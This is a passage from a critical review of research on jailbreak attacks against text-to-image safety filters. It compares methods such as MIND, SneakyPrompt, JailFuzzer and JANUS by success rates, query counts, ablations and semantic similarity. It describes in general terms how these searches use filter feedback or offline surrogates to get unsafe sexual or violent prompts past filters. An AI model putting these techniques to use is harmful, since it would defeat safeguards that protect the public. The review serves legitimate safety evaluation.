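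With both surrogates, the method's average success rate on six open systems was 29.2% by one image detector and 33.3% by another, when each prompt had four chances to produce an unsafe image. It beat the strongest rival by about eight and 12 percentage points, respectively. SneakyPrompt was among the rivals, but it received no feedback from the tested systems. Li and colleagues ran its search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different filter, then reused the finished prompts in the test. The comparison is therefore between ways of guessing offline, and it provides little evidence about whether a good guess beats a search on the target itself.

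It also does not separate the effect of the starting candidates from that of the local search. Li and colleagues screen possible changes in advance so that the search starts with promising ones. Without the screening, the success rate measured by the first detector fell from 29.2% to 25.7%. They did not test the screened candidates without the search.

### Tuning a single number

JANUS is a compromise between the two views. Before querying the image generator, it builds two random sources of prompts. One stays close to the target prompt, and the other stays close to a version with the forbidden words removed. If "cat" were forbidden, "a cat asleep on a sofa" would become roughly "asleep on a sofa". JANUS then learns a single number $\alpha$, the share of prompts to draw from the source that keeps the forbidden words. Zheng and colleagues present this as an alternative that takes less compute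 than training a large language model.

The feedback comes from the target system. A blocked prompt earns nothing, and a prompt that passes earns a score for how unsafe the picture is. If the two sources have average rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the average for a mixture is

$$\alpha R_1+(1-\alpha)R_2,$$

which is highest when the program draws only from the better source. JANUS avoids this extreme by also rewarding variety. Even so, the replies have very little to decide, because the two sources already contain most of what the program knows.

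On Stable Diffusion 3.5, JANUS succeeded 43.2% of the time when it could generate eight images per prompt. The best rival reached 25.3% and SneakyPrompt 11.2%. In a separate test of its parts, the full version of JANUS scored 44.5%. Its score fell to 26.9% with one source instead of two, and to 32.3% with a fixed reward instead of a graded one. The choice of sources mattered somewhat more than the grading of the reward, but 12 points is a large loss for a method that adjusts only one number.

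### Services with undisclosed filters

If these methods have only moved the feedback offline, their advantage should shrink on services whose filters differ from the ones they learned from. In the table, success requires an unsafe picture, and the figures for Huang and colleagues' method come from the later re-tests.

| Method | Feedback used to build the prompts | Open systems | Services with undisclosed filters |
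|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | None from an image generator | 13% | DALL·E 3: 2.1%; Midjourney: 2.1%; GPT-image-2: 20.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Scores from local surrogates | 29.2% | GPT-image-2: 26.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replies during training | 90% | DALL·E 3: 66%; Midjourney: 62% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Replies from the target | 43.2% | DALL·E 3: 3.4%; Midjourney: 2.6% |

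The attacks alone can't explain why results on DALL·E 3 range from about 2% to 66%. Zheng and colleagues used 200 prompts from the Civitai website and a detector for unsafe images. Zhang and colleagues selected their own prompts and asked a vision-language model three yes-or-no questions about each picture, counting it as unsafe if at least two answers were yes. One question was whether the picture was unsuitable for public viewing, which is a broad criterion.

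The Reason2Attack preprint also reports results for unaltered prompts, though only for sexual and violent content. On Midjourney, 50% of the unaltered prompts already produced an unsafe picture, and the method raised this to 64%. For violent prompts the rate rose only from 72% to 73%, so the attack contributed almost nothing to the high score. On DALL·E 3, the rate rose from 9% to 68%. Zhang and colleagues wrote the attack prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so whatever made them work was not specific to that system's filters. This is the strongest result for good guesses on a closed service. The DALL·E 3 test did not include the untrained language model, so it is unclear whether the skill came from training or was already there.

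Li and colleagues' result on GPT-image-2 also held up well compared with their open systems, but the percentages imply only 45 prompts. Twelve successes out of 45 are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 41%. Li and colleagues did not report a success rate for the unaltered prompts. In PIXJAIL, Sheng and colleagues found success rates below 4% for all eleven attacks they tried on the same model.

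Only JANUS compares prompts with and without feedback from a closed service. On DALL·E 3, learning $\alpha$ from the replies worked better than any fixed value that Zheng and colleagues tried. In their test of the method's parts, the success rate was 1.39% with learning, 0.89% with the fixed reward and 0.69% with a single source. But the same full method scored 3.39% on DALL·E 3 in their main experiment, so the gap between its two runs was larger than any difference the test was meant to measure.

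## Does finer feedback save queries?

The most direct test of the claim is an ablation in the MIND paper, which weakens one part of the system at a time to measure what each contributes. Yang and colleagues ran MIND on SDXL with their 95 sexual prompts. They then ran it with "binary signals" in place of the judge (which sorts and scores the replies), without the defence profile, and without the memory of earlier successes.

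| Version | Targets solved, of 95 | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIND | 93 | 97.89% | 14.33 |
| Binary signals instead of the judge | 80 | 84.21% | 23.40 |
| No defence profile | 79 | 83.16% | 24.96 |
| No memory | 87 | 91.58% | 15.40 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages, which are averages over three runs. MIND solved 13 fewer targets with binary signals, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap is about six to 22 percentage points, so the judge probably helps. It also saved about nine queries per target, just under two rounds of five. The paper doesn't report the spread of the query counts, so the uncertainty in that saving is unknown.

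The success rates also depend on the nudity detector's confidence threshold. When Yang and colleagues raised it to 0.4, the full system's success rate on SDXL fell to 78.95%, a loss of 18 targets. They did not repeat the ablation at the higher threshold, so the gap between the versions might be different there.

### What the binary version could still see

The "binary" version used three yes-or-no checks per reply, not a single bit: whether the detector found nudity, whether the CLIP similarity reached a threshold, and whether the reply matched a refusal. Yang and colleagues do not explain how the program combined them. If the program kept the three answers separate, it could still distinguish all the kinds of reply in MIND's scheme, except that it could not tell black images from sanitised pictures. In that case the experiment mostly measures the value of graded scores.

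MIND's judge supplies the evidence for its defence profile, so weakening the judge also weakens the profile. The version without a profile kept the judge's graded scores but solved 79 targets, one fewer than the version with binary signals. Graded scores alone were therefore no better than binary signals with a poorly informed profile.

The judge may help mainly by informing the profile, so that removing either one loses the same benefit. Or the two may contribute separately and be worth about the same. A version without either would help distinguish these explanations. It would solve about 66 targets if the two contributed separately and their effects added up, and about 80 if the judge helped through the profile. Yang and colleagues did not run that version.

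### SDXL may have had no filter

MIND's case against coarse feedback rests on three kinds of failure: refusals, blocked images and sanitised pictures. The ablation can test all three only if SDXL could produce them. Yang and colleagues list SDXL among their "real-world" systems, but they describe adding filters only to Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the JailFuzzer paper, Dong and colleagues write that SDXL and two other open models "inherently lack safety mechanisms", so they added their own filters. SDXL's official demo does have an image filter, so whether SDXL could produce these failures depends on which version Yang and colleagues ran.

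If the test used the plain model, the model never refused a prompt or returned a black square, so every query produced a picture. The judge's only advantage over the binary version would then be that it measured how unsafe the picture was and how well it matched, instead of recording a yes or a no. Such a test would not measure the value of knowing which filter acted.

If SDXL ran without a filter, SneakyPrompt would have received a graded score for every query, so coarse feedback could not explain why it solved only five of the 95 targets there. Its stopping rule may be the reason. SneakyPrompt stops once a picture is similar enough to the target text, whether or not a detector would find nudity in it, while MIND searches for pictures that the detector flags. Yang and colleagues say that all methods received identical output signals, but they do not say whether they changed SneakyPrompt's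 stopping rule.

### One result measured twice

The drop in success and the rise in queries look like two pieces of evidence, but they may be nearly the same one. Suppose that every query has the same chance $p$ of success and that the search gives up after 50. The share of targets it solves is

$$1-(1-p)^{50},$$

and the average number of queries, with each failure counted as 50, is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{50}}{p}.$$

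To solve 84.21% of targets, the search needs $p=3.6\%$, which gives an average of about 23 queries. To solve 97.89%, it needs $p=7.4\%$, which gives about 13. If the program always finishes a round of five before it stops, the averages rise to about 25 and 15. The reported figures, 23.40 and 14.33, lie between these predictions. The query counts therefore add little to what the success rates already show. (The version without memory is an exception. The same calculation predicts 19 to 21 queries, and the reported average is 15.40.)

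On this reading, the judge about doubled each query's chance of success. That is a useful gain, but it doesn't show that MIND learned more about a target as the search went on. Such learning would raise the success rate in later rounds, but the averages can't show whether this happened, partly because the targets left for those rounds tend to be the hardest.

Yang and colleagues do not say whether their averages include failed searches. The calculation suggests that they do, since the binary version's successful searches alone should have averaged only 18 to 20 queries. The answer affects the size of the saving:

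| What the average covers | Full MIND | Binary signals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 14.3 | 23.4 | 1.6 |
| Successes only, if the printed figures include failures | 13.6 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| All targets, if the printed figures leave failures out | 15.1 | 27.6 | 1.8 |

The middle row probably understates the benefit, because the full version's successes include at least 13 targets that the binary version could not solve.

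### The best rival used no replies

MIND's comparison with other attacks shows much larger gaps than the ablation. These are its average success rates over 16 defences and services for sexual prompts, and over five for violent ones:

| Method | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 13.49% | 56.4% |
| JailFuzzer | 21.12% | 32.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 47.44% | 58.8% |
| MIND, with a Llama model writing the prompts | 72.04% | 84.8% |

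MMA-Diffusion, the strongest rival, follows gradients inside an open model instead of learning from replies. Yang and colleagues class it as a white-box attack, one that needs access to a model's internal calculations. None of the three commercial services in the test gives that access, so MMA-Diffusion's prompts for them must have come from an open model. Even so, it did better than both searches that could use the services' replies:

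| Service | SneakyPrompt | JailFuzzer | MMA-Diffusion | MIND (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.5 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 30.5% | 91.6% |
| Seedream-5.0 | 2.1% | 6.3% | 32.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 1.1% | 5.3% | 22.1% | 70.5% |

Coarse feedback can't be the main reason SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer did so badly here, because a method with no feedback from the services did several times better. MIND's lead over MMA-Diffusion could still come from feedback, or from the language models that write and advise on its prompts.

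The results for violent prompts support the same conclusion. Across the four settings that appear in both tests, SneakyPrompt's average success rate was 11.6% for sexual prompts and 54.5% for violent ones, while MIND's was 85.3% and 88.0%. MIND's lead shrank from a factor of about seven to 1.6, although both methods used the same kinds of feedback in both tests. On Safe Latent Diffusion, SneakyPrompt's success rate was 58%, higher than the 41% for the version of MIND that uses a Vicuna model. The subject, the choice of prompts and the detector clearly have a large effect on success rates, and any of these effects could be mistaken for an effect of feedback.

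In six of the 16 settings, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a single added filter. A word list can only reject the text and an image classifier can only withhold the picture, so once the first block reveals which kind of filter is present, labelling later blocks as "text" or "image" adds no information. MIND still solved every target protected by the word list, while SneakyPrompt solved 29.5%, so most of MIND's lead there must come from something other than sorting blocks by type.

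One possible explanation is the help MIND gets from other models. Its judge uses Qwen3-VL-235B, a vision-language model with 235 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnoses the failures and writes the advice. JailFuzzer's original version uses models with 13 billion parameters, and SneakyPrompt's policy is a small network that starts each search untrained. Yang and colleagues did not test JailFuzzer with MIND's larger models.

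The MIND paper also gives no query counts for any rival method. Its only direct comparison of efficiency is with JailFuzzer. On targets that both methods solved, MIND took 121 seconds per target and JailFuzzer took 435. Time depends on the speed of the local models as well as the number of queries, so the claim that MIND saves queries rests on the ablation.

### What the older ablations found

Experiments in the earlier papers compare versions of a single method, which makes them easier to interpret than comparisons between methods. In one of them, the version with less feedback used fewer queries. Against Stable Diffusion's own checker, SneakyPrompt's default version averaged 9.51 queries with a bypass rate of 100%. The local variant, which receives only pass-or-fail feedback, averaged 2.18 queries with a bypass rate of 96.42%.

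The variant also produced worse pictures, so it saved queries partly by accepting weaker results. It used a smaller vocabulary too, which by itself tends to lower the query count. The variant shows how easily a search can cut its query count by checking less or doing the work offline, not that feedback is harmful.

Liu and colleagues tested TCBS-Attack with parts of its feedback removed, using 200 prompts against a text classifier and Stable Diffusion's image checker. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of four images passed the filters and was judged unsafe by a detector.

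| Feedback that the search used | Targets solved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both filters | 59 |
| Text verdict only, without the image score | 47 |
| Image score only, without the text verdict | 27 |
| Neither filter | 25 |

The search succeeded on 32 fewer targets without the one-bit text verdict and on 12 fewer without the graded image score, though the second drop is small enough to be chance. The text classifier was the harder obstacle, since only 45% of the full method's prompts passed it, while 82% of its images passed the image checker. In this experiment, getting feedback on the harder obstacle mattered more than getting graded feedback.

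Gao and colleagues did a similar test on HTS-Attack, with a text classifier as the filter. They removed either the token search, which uses the replies, or the first step, which replaces sensitive words before any query. Both removals weakened the attack, but removing the first step weakened it more. They conclude that a less sensitive starting prompt matters a lot when queries are limited, which supports the rival view.

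### Query counts from six papers

The query counts in this table come from very different conditions. SD stands for Stable Diffusion. The rows from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, especially those for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

| Search and year | Target and filter | Query budget | Average queries | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, 2023 | SD 1.4, own image checker | 60 | 9.5 | 100% |
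| SneakyPrompt, 2023 | DALL·E 2, undisclosed | 60 | 24.5 | 57.2% |
| JailFuzzer, 2024 | SD 1.4, own image checker | 54 | 7.0 | 100% |
| JailFuzzer, 2024 | DALL·E 3, undisclosed | 54 | 15.3 | 81.9% |
| HTS-Attack, 2024 | SD 1.4, text classifier | 50 | Not reported | 44.0% |
| DiffZOO, 2024 | Six SD models that suppress nudity | About 1,970 | Not reported | 58.3% |
| TCBS-Attack, 2025 | SD 1.4, text classifier and image checker | 1,000 | 532 | 29.5% |
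| MIND, 2026 | SDXL, no filter named | 50 | 14.3 | 97.9% |

In the SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer rows, success means a prompt passed and its picture had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26. In the other rows, a detector had to find unsafe content. For HTS-Attack and TCBS-Attack, a finished prompt succeeded if any of its four images did. DiffZOO's budget is a low estimate based on the settings Dang and colleagues report.

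TCBS-Attack's average of 532 queries and JailFuzzer's seven measure different things. TCBS-Attack runs a population of ten for 50 rounds, which alone takes 500 queries, so its average suggests that it usually runs to the end instead of stopping at the first success.

SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer are the best-matched pair. Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer with the same model, kinds of filter, target prompts and similarity threshold as SneakyPrompt, and nearly the same budget. Averaged over six filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SneakyPrompt needed 14.7 queries and JailFuzzer 8.5, a ratio of 1.7. Against the harmless cat-and-dog classifier, SneakyPrompt averaged 17.3 and JailFuzzer 10.1.

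JailFuzzer's advantage is close to the factor of 1.6 in MIND's ablation, but it could also come from JailFuzzer's memory and language models. For the cat-and-dog test, Dong and colleagues also told the language models what type of filter they faced, a much more useful hint than any single reply. Against the simplest filter, the word list, SneakyPrompt needed 2.3 queries and JailFuzzer needed 2.9.

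### The same attack in a rival's hands

The success rates of SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer change a lot when other researchers rerun them. MIND's tests include five filters that match those in the original papers. The first and third columns give the original results, and the others give MIND's.

| Filter | SneakyPrompt, original | SneakyPrompt, in MIND | JailFuzzer, original | JailFuzzer, in MIND | MIND (Llama) |
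|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 29.5% | 100% | 64.2% | 100% |
| Text classifier | 78.8% | 28.4% | 88.3% | 28.4% | 88.4% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 37.9% | 100% | 37.9% | 100% |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 99.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's own checker | 100% | 20.0% | 100% | 12.6% | 86.3% |

MIND's own results look almost the same as those Dong and colleagues originally reported for JailFuzzer. Much of the drop probably comes from the change in what counts as success, from a matching picture to one in which a detector finds nudity. The prompts and the version of Stable Diffusion also differ.

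SneakyPrompt's original rates also conflict with the paper's own definition, which divides by all queries. Searches averaged 9.51 queries, so a rate of 100% would be impossible under that definition. The printed figures must therefore use another denominator, probably the number of target prompts.

Other reruns disagree just as much. Against what seems to be the same text classifier, SneakyPrompt's prompts passed 76.5% of the time in Gao and colleagues' tests and 19.0% in Liu and colleagues', although the second group allowed 20 times as many queries. HTS-Attack's rate fell from 81.5% in its own paper to 27.5% in Liu and colleagues' rerun, which altered one of the method's steps. Liu and colleagues also capped DiffZOO at 1,000 queries, about half of what its original settings allow. Even without bad faith, rivals' reruns tend to understate what a method can do, because researchers know their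 own method best and are likely to tune it most carefully.

Liu and colleagues also ran one test at an equal budget of 100 queries. Of 30 target prompts, SneakyPrompt solved 11, HTS-Attack 17 and TCBS-Attack 18 according to one detector. According to another, they solved 8, 14 and 18. Even if the violation score accounts for TCBS-Attack's whole lead over HTS-Attack, it added only one target by the first detector and four by the second.

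### How to count a query fairly

An average query count can make a worse search look better. Suppose two programs each try to get 100 pictures past the cat-and-dog filter, with at most 50 queries per picture. Program A succeeds on 60 pictures, using five queries each, and fails on the other 40. Program B succeeds on 90, using 15 queries each, and fails on ten.

| Measure | Program A | Program B |
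|---|---|---|
| Average over successes | 5 | 15 |
| Average over all targets | 23 | 18.5 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 38.3 | 20.6 |

Program A seems three times as efficient by the first measure but about half as efficient by the last. Plotting the share of targets solved against the number of queries, up to the budget, would avoid this problem. It would also show whether a few hard targets take up most of the queries. That may be the case for JailFuzzer, whose query counts in the cat-and-dog test average ten with a standard deviation of 15.

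These averages leave out some of the work. HTS-Attack and SneakyPrompt's variant screen prompts locally, which saves money for someone who pays per query, but that saving doesn't come from the replies. In MIND and JailFuzzer, which use memories, later targets benefit from queries spent on earlier ones, so their averages would probably be higher for someone with only a few prompts to test. In MIND's ablation, removing the memory added only about one query per target but led to six fewer successes.

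### The comparison nobody has run

A fair test would keep everything fixed except the feedback. The same program would start from the same candidates, use the same language models and attack the same targets on a system with a text filter, an image filter and some suppression inside the generator. Only the information passed back to the program would change:

- nothing, so that every new prompt is a fresh guess
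- success or failure
- a picture or a block, with a similarity score for each picture
- the kind of outcome, without scores
- the kind of outcome and the scores
- the kind and scores of some other, randomly chosen attempt.

The fourth version would isolate the value of knowing the failure mode, which MIND's ablation does not do. The last would check whether the program uses the feedback. If misleading replies worked as well as true ones, the gains would have to come from the language models. Every version would need the same budget, and a detector not used in the search should judge the pictures.

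The test would also need more targets. With 95 per version, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more. To detect a rise from 84% to 90%, it would need about 490 per version, or fewer if the analysis compares the versions target by target.

MIND's experiments already include a suitable system. Yang and colleagues combined a text classifier, Stable Diffusion's image checker and Safe Latent Diffusion, so the system could refuse a prompt, block an image or return a sanitised picture. The full method solved only 18 to 23 of the 95 targets there, compared with 93 on SDXL, which leaves much more room for improvement.

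## Does coarse feedback make the search lose the meaning?

In the MIND paper, Yang and colleagues blame coarse feedback for both wasted queries and "severe semantic collapse", the loss of the target prompt's meaning. Searches can fail this way, but coarse feedback is only one possible cause. A search can also lose the prompt's meaning if its objective never included that meaning.

### How the cat disappears

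Suppose a search against the cat-and-dog filter has a large pool of prompts. Faithful prompts clearly ask for a cat on a sofa, vague prompts hint at some animal, and empty prompts ask only for a sofa. The filter passes 5% of the faithful prompts, 30% of the vague ones and 95% of the empty ones. After each round, the search copies the prompts that passed and drops the rest.

| Round | Faithful | Vague | Empty |
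|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| 2 | 3% | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 9% | 91% |

The pool's bypass rate rises from 13% to 89%, but almost none of its prompts still describe a cat.

Now suppose the search keeps a prompt only if it passes and the picture shows a cat on a sofa. If, among the prompts that pass, 80% of the faithful ones, 10% of the vague ones and none of the empty ones give the right picture, the overall success rates are 4%, 3% and 0%. After one round the pool is 88% faithful, 12% vague and 0% empty, so the drift has stopped even though the feedback is still one bit.

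This single bit still gives the search no direction. At the start, fewer than 4% of attempts succeed, and at that rate a search limited to 50 attempts has about a 16% chance of never succeeding. Until the first success, a blocked request for a cat and a picture of an empty sofa count as equal failures. If the program keeps making random changes during that time, they are more likely to remove the cat than to put it back. Coarse feedback can therefore allow some drift even when the objective includes meaning, but it doesn't reward that drift.

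### An objective that leaves meaning out

In the JANUS paper, Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier methods of optimising prompts share "a fundamental limitation", which is that their objectives don't explicitly model the true goal of the attack. They count an attack as successful only if the picture reaches one threshold for similarity to the target and another for harmful content. If they are right, a search could keep the meaning by changing what counts as success, even if each reply still gave only one bit.

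In SneakyPrompt, Yang and colleagues list keeping the target prompt's meaning as the first of three objectives. They describe the task as finding the overlap between two regions, one containing prompts close in meaning to the target and the other containing prompts that the filter accepts. Even SneakyPrompt's local variant, which gets only pass-or-fail feedback, protects the meaning by comparing texts before each query. The searcher can do this without help from the service because it always has the target prompt.

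DiffZOO has the opposite combination, a graded score that ignores whether the picture matches the target prompt.

Even a graded objective that includes meaning can fail if it gives too much weight to passing. Li and colleagues used only graded scores in their zero-query search, but in a pilot study they found that a stricter limit on how risky a prompt could look produced prompts that were "safe but semantically hollow". They give no figures, so this evidence is only anecdotal. MIND's reward has a similar weakness, since it ranks an empty sofa above a blocked cat.

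### MIND's similarity scores

If coarse feedback caused severe collapse, SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer should have much lower CLIP similarities than MIND. The table gives the averages that Yang and colleagues report for MIND and five other methods. Two of these, DACA and Ring-A-Bell, don't use the filter's replies to guide a search. DACA has a language model rewrite the target prompt, and Ring-A-Bell works on how a text encoder represents a concept.

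| Method | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.3345 | 0.3114 |
| DACA | 0.3291 | 0.2917 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.3072 | 0.2972 |
| JailFuzzer | 0.3016 | 0.3102 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.2375 | 0.2822 |
| MIND (Vicuna) | 0.3052 | 0.3170 |
| MIND (Llama) | 0.3001 | 0.3105 |

SneakyPrompt scores slightly higher than both versions of MIND on sexual prompts and 0.013 to 0.020 lower on violent prompts. JailFuzzer scores close to MIND on both types of prompt. Only Ring-A-Bell averages below 0.26, so the table shows no collapse in scores for the searches that Yang and colleagues criticise for coarse feedback.

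However, these averages cover only successful pictures, so they can't show a collapse among the failures. If a program produced ten good pictures of cats with a similarity of 0.30 and 90 empty sofas with 0.20, this method would report 0.30, while the average over all 100 would be 0.21. SneakyPrompt's score for sexual prompts comes from the 13% of targets it solved. Yang and colleagues point out that competing methods that solve fewer targets are scored on easier ones. This is a fair defence of MIND's unremarkable scores, but it also means the table can't support their claim about collapse.

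The paper corrects for this problem in one case, by comparing MIND with MMA-Diffusion only on targets that both had solved. On those targets, MIND scored 0.3159 and MMA-Diffusion 0.3045, which reverses the order in the table. But these scores are hard to reconcile with the original figures. MIND's success rates are so high that at least 65% of MMA-Diffusion's successes must be on targets MIND also solved. If both calculations covered the same 16 settings, MMA-Diffusion's other successes would have to average at least 0.39, more than any average in the paper. The correction may have covered only some of the settings. The paper makes no such comparison for SneakyPrompt or JailFuzzer.

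### The ablation and the stricter test

MIND's ablation is a better test because it compares versions of the same program. On SDXL, the full version averaged 0.3174 and the version with binary signals averaged 0.3142. The binary signals included a CLIP threshold, so the feedback still partly measured meaning. The version without a defence profile had the lowest average, 0.3074, even though it kept the judge's graded scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that "semantic fidelity is preserved" in all the versions, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that binary feedback causes collapse.

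They also applied a stricter test, in which a picture must be unsafe and have a similarity of at least 0.26. They write that "all methods show reduced ASR" under this test, but they tabulate results only for MIND, and the supplement has no figures for the other methods. Across the eight settings in the table, the Llama version's successes fell from 588 to 516 out of 760, and the Vicuna version's from 564 to 512. By this standard, about one in eight of the Llama version's successes missed the subject overall, and about one in four did on Safe Latent Diffusion.

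One of the averages in this table must be wrong or come from a different run. The stricter test removes pictures that score below 0.26, which can only raise the average. The average does rise in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by amounts that imply the removed pictures averaged between 0.22 and 0.25. But for the Llama version on SDXL it falls from 0.3174 to 0.3139, which would require the two removed pictures to have averaged 0.48.

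The full version's score in the ablation is also 0.3174. If the stricter figure is correct, the full version's true average can't have been above 0.3127. That is below the 0.3142 for binary signals, so the small advantage of finer feedback would disappear.

### Prompts that pass and show nothing forbidden

To find out what happens in failed attempts, researchers have to check every picture that passes. Li and colleagues report enough data to do this for several attacks. The table covers their tests with 150 target prompts and ShieldGemma, a prompt filter based on a language model. It shows how many altered prompts passed and how many of those gave an unsafe picture at the first attempt on each of three Stable Diffusion models, according to the MHSC detector. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

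| Attack | Passed the filter | Unsafe on 1.5 | Unsafe on SDXL | Unsafe on 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 89 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| SneakyPrompt | 49 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 48 | 45 | 19 | 11 |
| Li and colleagues | 74 | 39 | 20 | 23 |

On each of the three models, more than 80% of the DACA prompts that passed produced a harmless picture. Li and colleagues think attacks like this keep enough of the text to pass but lose the visual concept. The similar results across models support this explanation because they suggest that the problem lies in the prompts.

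MMA-Diffusion shows that a prompt can also keep its meaning for one model and lose it for another. Its prompts produced 45 unsafe pictures out of 48 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose text encoder it had used to construct them. The same 48 prompts produced only 11 on version 3.5. An attack can therefore seem much less effective when someone runs its prompts on a different generator.

Coarse feedback can't explain either result, because DACA and MMA-Diffusion received no feedback from the systems in the test. SneakyPrompt did use feedback in its search, but from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different filter. A new filter is more likely to pass finished prompts that have lost the forbidden content, so the prompts that passed could make SneakyPrompt seem to lose that content more often than it did. Against a simpler text classifier, 50 of SneakyPrompt's prompts passed and 14 to 20 of those gave an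 unsafe picture, a much higher share than with ShieldGemma.

On the commercial service GPT-image-2, all 45 of MMA-Diffusion's prompts and 42 of DACA's passed. MHSC flagged none of the first pictures from these prompts as unsafe, and the average similarities were only 0.212 and 0.219. The prompts may have lost their meaning, or the service may have sanitised the pictures. Li and colleagues count any returned picture as a pass, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

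### OptJail's trade-off between passing and matching

*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents OptJail, a search in which a language model rewrites the target prompt using the text filter's reasons for rejecting earlier versions and the similarity of any pictures. The 200 target prompts come from SneakyPrompt and are mostly sexual. The unaltered prompts had an average similarity of 0.288 on the same image generator, a reference point that MIND lacks.

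Chen and colleagues say that existing attacks show "a sharp trade-off" between getting past the filter and keeping the meaning. These are their results against ShieldLM, a filter based on a language model. QF-PGD is another attack that doesn't query the filter.

| Attack | Passed the text filter | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 79.2% | 0.2283 |
| JailFuzzer | 73.5% | 0.2701 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 26.0% | 0.2285 |
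| Huang and colleagues | 20.5% | 0.2792 |
| QF-PGD | 12.5% | 0.2758 |
| SneakyPrompt | 8.9% | 0.2625 |
| OptJail | 99.0% | 0.2762 |

The six older attacks show only a weak trade-off between passing and similarity. The correlation is about −0.39, which could easily be chance with so few methods. JailFuzzer does fairly well on both measures, and MMA-Diffusion does badly on both. DACA fits the pattern best, but its 79.2% may come from only 24 prompts, since the paper elsewhere mentions a DACA sample of that size and 19 successes out of 24 would give the same figure.

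The two lowest similarities again belong to attacks that didn't consult the filter. SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer, which did, scored 0.2625 and 0.2701. The paper defines these averages to exclude failures, so they have the same limitation as MIND's.

OptJail's ablation is more informative because it adds one kind of feedback at a time. Each row in the table includes everything in the rows above it.

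| Version | Passed the text filter | Passed the image filter | CLIP similarity | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 29.5% | 58.0% | 0.2579 | 1.0 |
| Repeated rewrites without feedback | 47.0% | 62.5% | 0.2457 | 22.4 |
| Feedback from the text filter | 91.5% | 66.5% | 0.2557 | 14.5 |
| Feedback on similarity | 88.0% | 56.5% | 0.2760 | 11.3 |
| Examples of failed attempts | 99.0% | 59.0% | 0.2762 | 8.5 |

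Repeated rewriting without feedback got more prompts past the filter but lowered the average similarity. If the prompts that passed at the first attempt kept their average of 0.2579, the additional ones averaged about 0.225. This drop is consistent with undirected changes gradually losing the original prompt's meaning.

Feedback from the text filter then raised the similarity by 0.010, even though the filter doesn't measure whether the picture matches the target. This is some of the best evidence that more detailed feedback about blocks can protect meaning. A model that is told why the filter rejected a prompt may need fewer rewrites and so have fewer chances to drift. The gain is also well above the finished search's standard deviation of 0.0015 over five runs. But the experiment compares a detailed reason with no feedback, so it doesn't show whether a bare "rejected" would have done as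 well.

Adding similarity to the feedback raised the average by another 0.020, twice the previous gain. Part of this gain is automatic, because the search now accepts a picture only if it scores at least 0.26. A yes-or-no check at the same threshold would also have raised the average. Making a match part of the objective therefore seems to have mattered more than including the reason for a block in the feedback.

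The same change lowered the pass rate on the image filter from 66.5% to 56.5%. A picture that shows more of what the target prompt asked for gives the filter more to detect, so some trade-off remains however good the feedback is. Chen and colleagues then added another component aimed at the image filter, which raised the pass rate to 75.5% but lowered the similarity to 0.2715. In their main results, they report the 75.5% pass rate with a similarity of 0.2762, but no version in the ablation had both figures.

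They also followed 20 hand-picked prompts through the search. In the first few steps, the filter's safety estimate for the prompt rose quickly while the prompt's similarity to the target text fell. The similarity recovered in later steps because the search couldn't stop without a match.

### How far the judges can be trusted

All of these results depend on CLIP or automatic detectors. Chen and colleagues checked CLIP by asking four people to label how well 200 pictures matched their target prompts.

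| Human label | CLIP below 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.26 | Above 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not aligned | 39 | 7 | 3 |
| Partly aligned | 5 | 47 | 8 |
| Fully aligned | 4 | 9 | 78 |

CLIP and the human labels agreed on 82% of the pictures. Of the 89 that scored above 0.26, people judged 78 fully aligned and only three not aligned. Another 13 fully aligned pictures scored below the threshold, so it is stricter than it needs to be. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another or which attacks produced the pictures. Still, the check suggests that CLIP can separate a good match from a complete miss. It doesn't justify drawing conclusions from a gap of 0.003, like the one in MIND's ablation.

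Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. DACA averaged 0.3291 on sexual prompts in the MIND paper, 0.2283 in Chen and colleagues' tests, and between 0.244 and 0.266 on Li and colleagues' open systems. DACA's own paper, *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023), reports that when the attacker reused earlier prompts, the similarity approached or exceeded a reference score. The target prompts and generators differ between these papers, and the MIND figure covers only the 7.5% of attempts that succeeded.

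A prompt's CLIP text similarity to the target can also stay high after the unsafe concept has gone. Li and colleagues warn that this can happen because CLIP treats a sentence rather like a bag of words, and they added separate penalties to their search to prevent it. Similarity between pictures and text may have the same problem. With ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt's pictures had an average similarity of 0.268, above the usual threshold, although MHSC classified only five of the 49 as unsafe.

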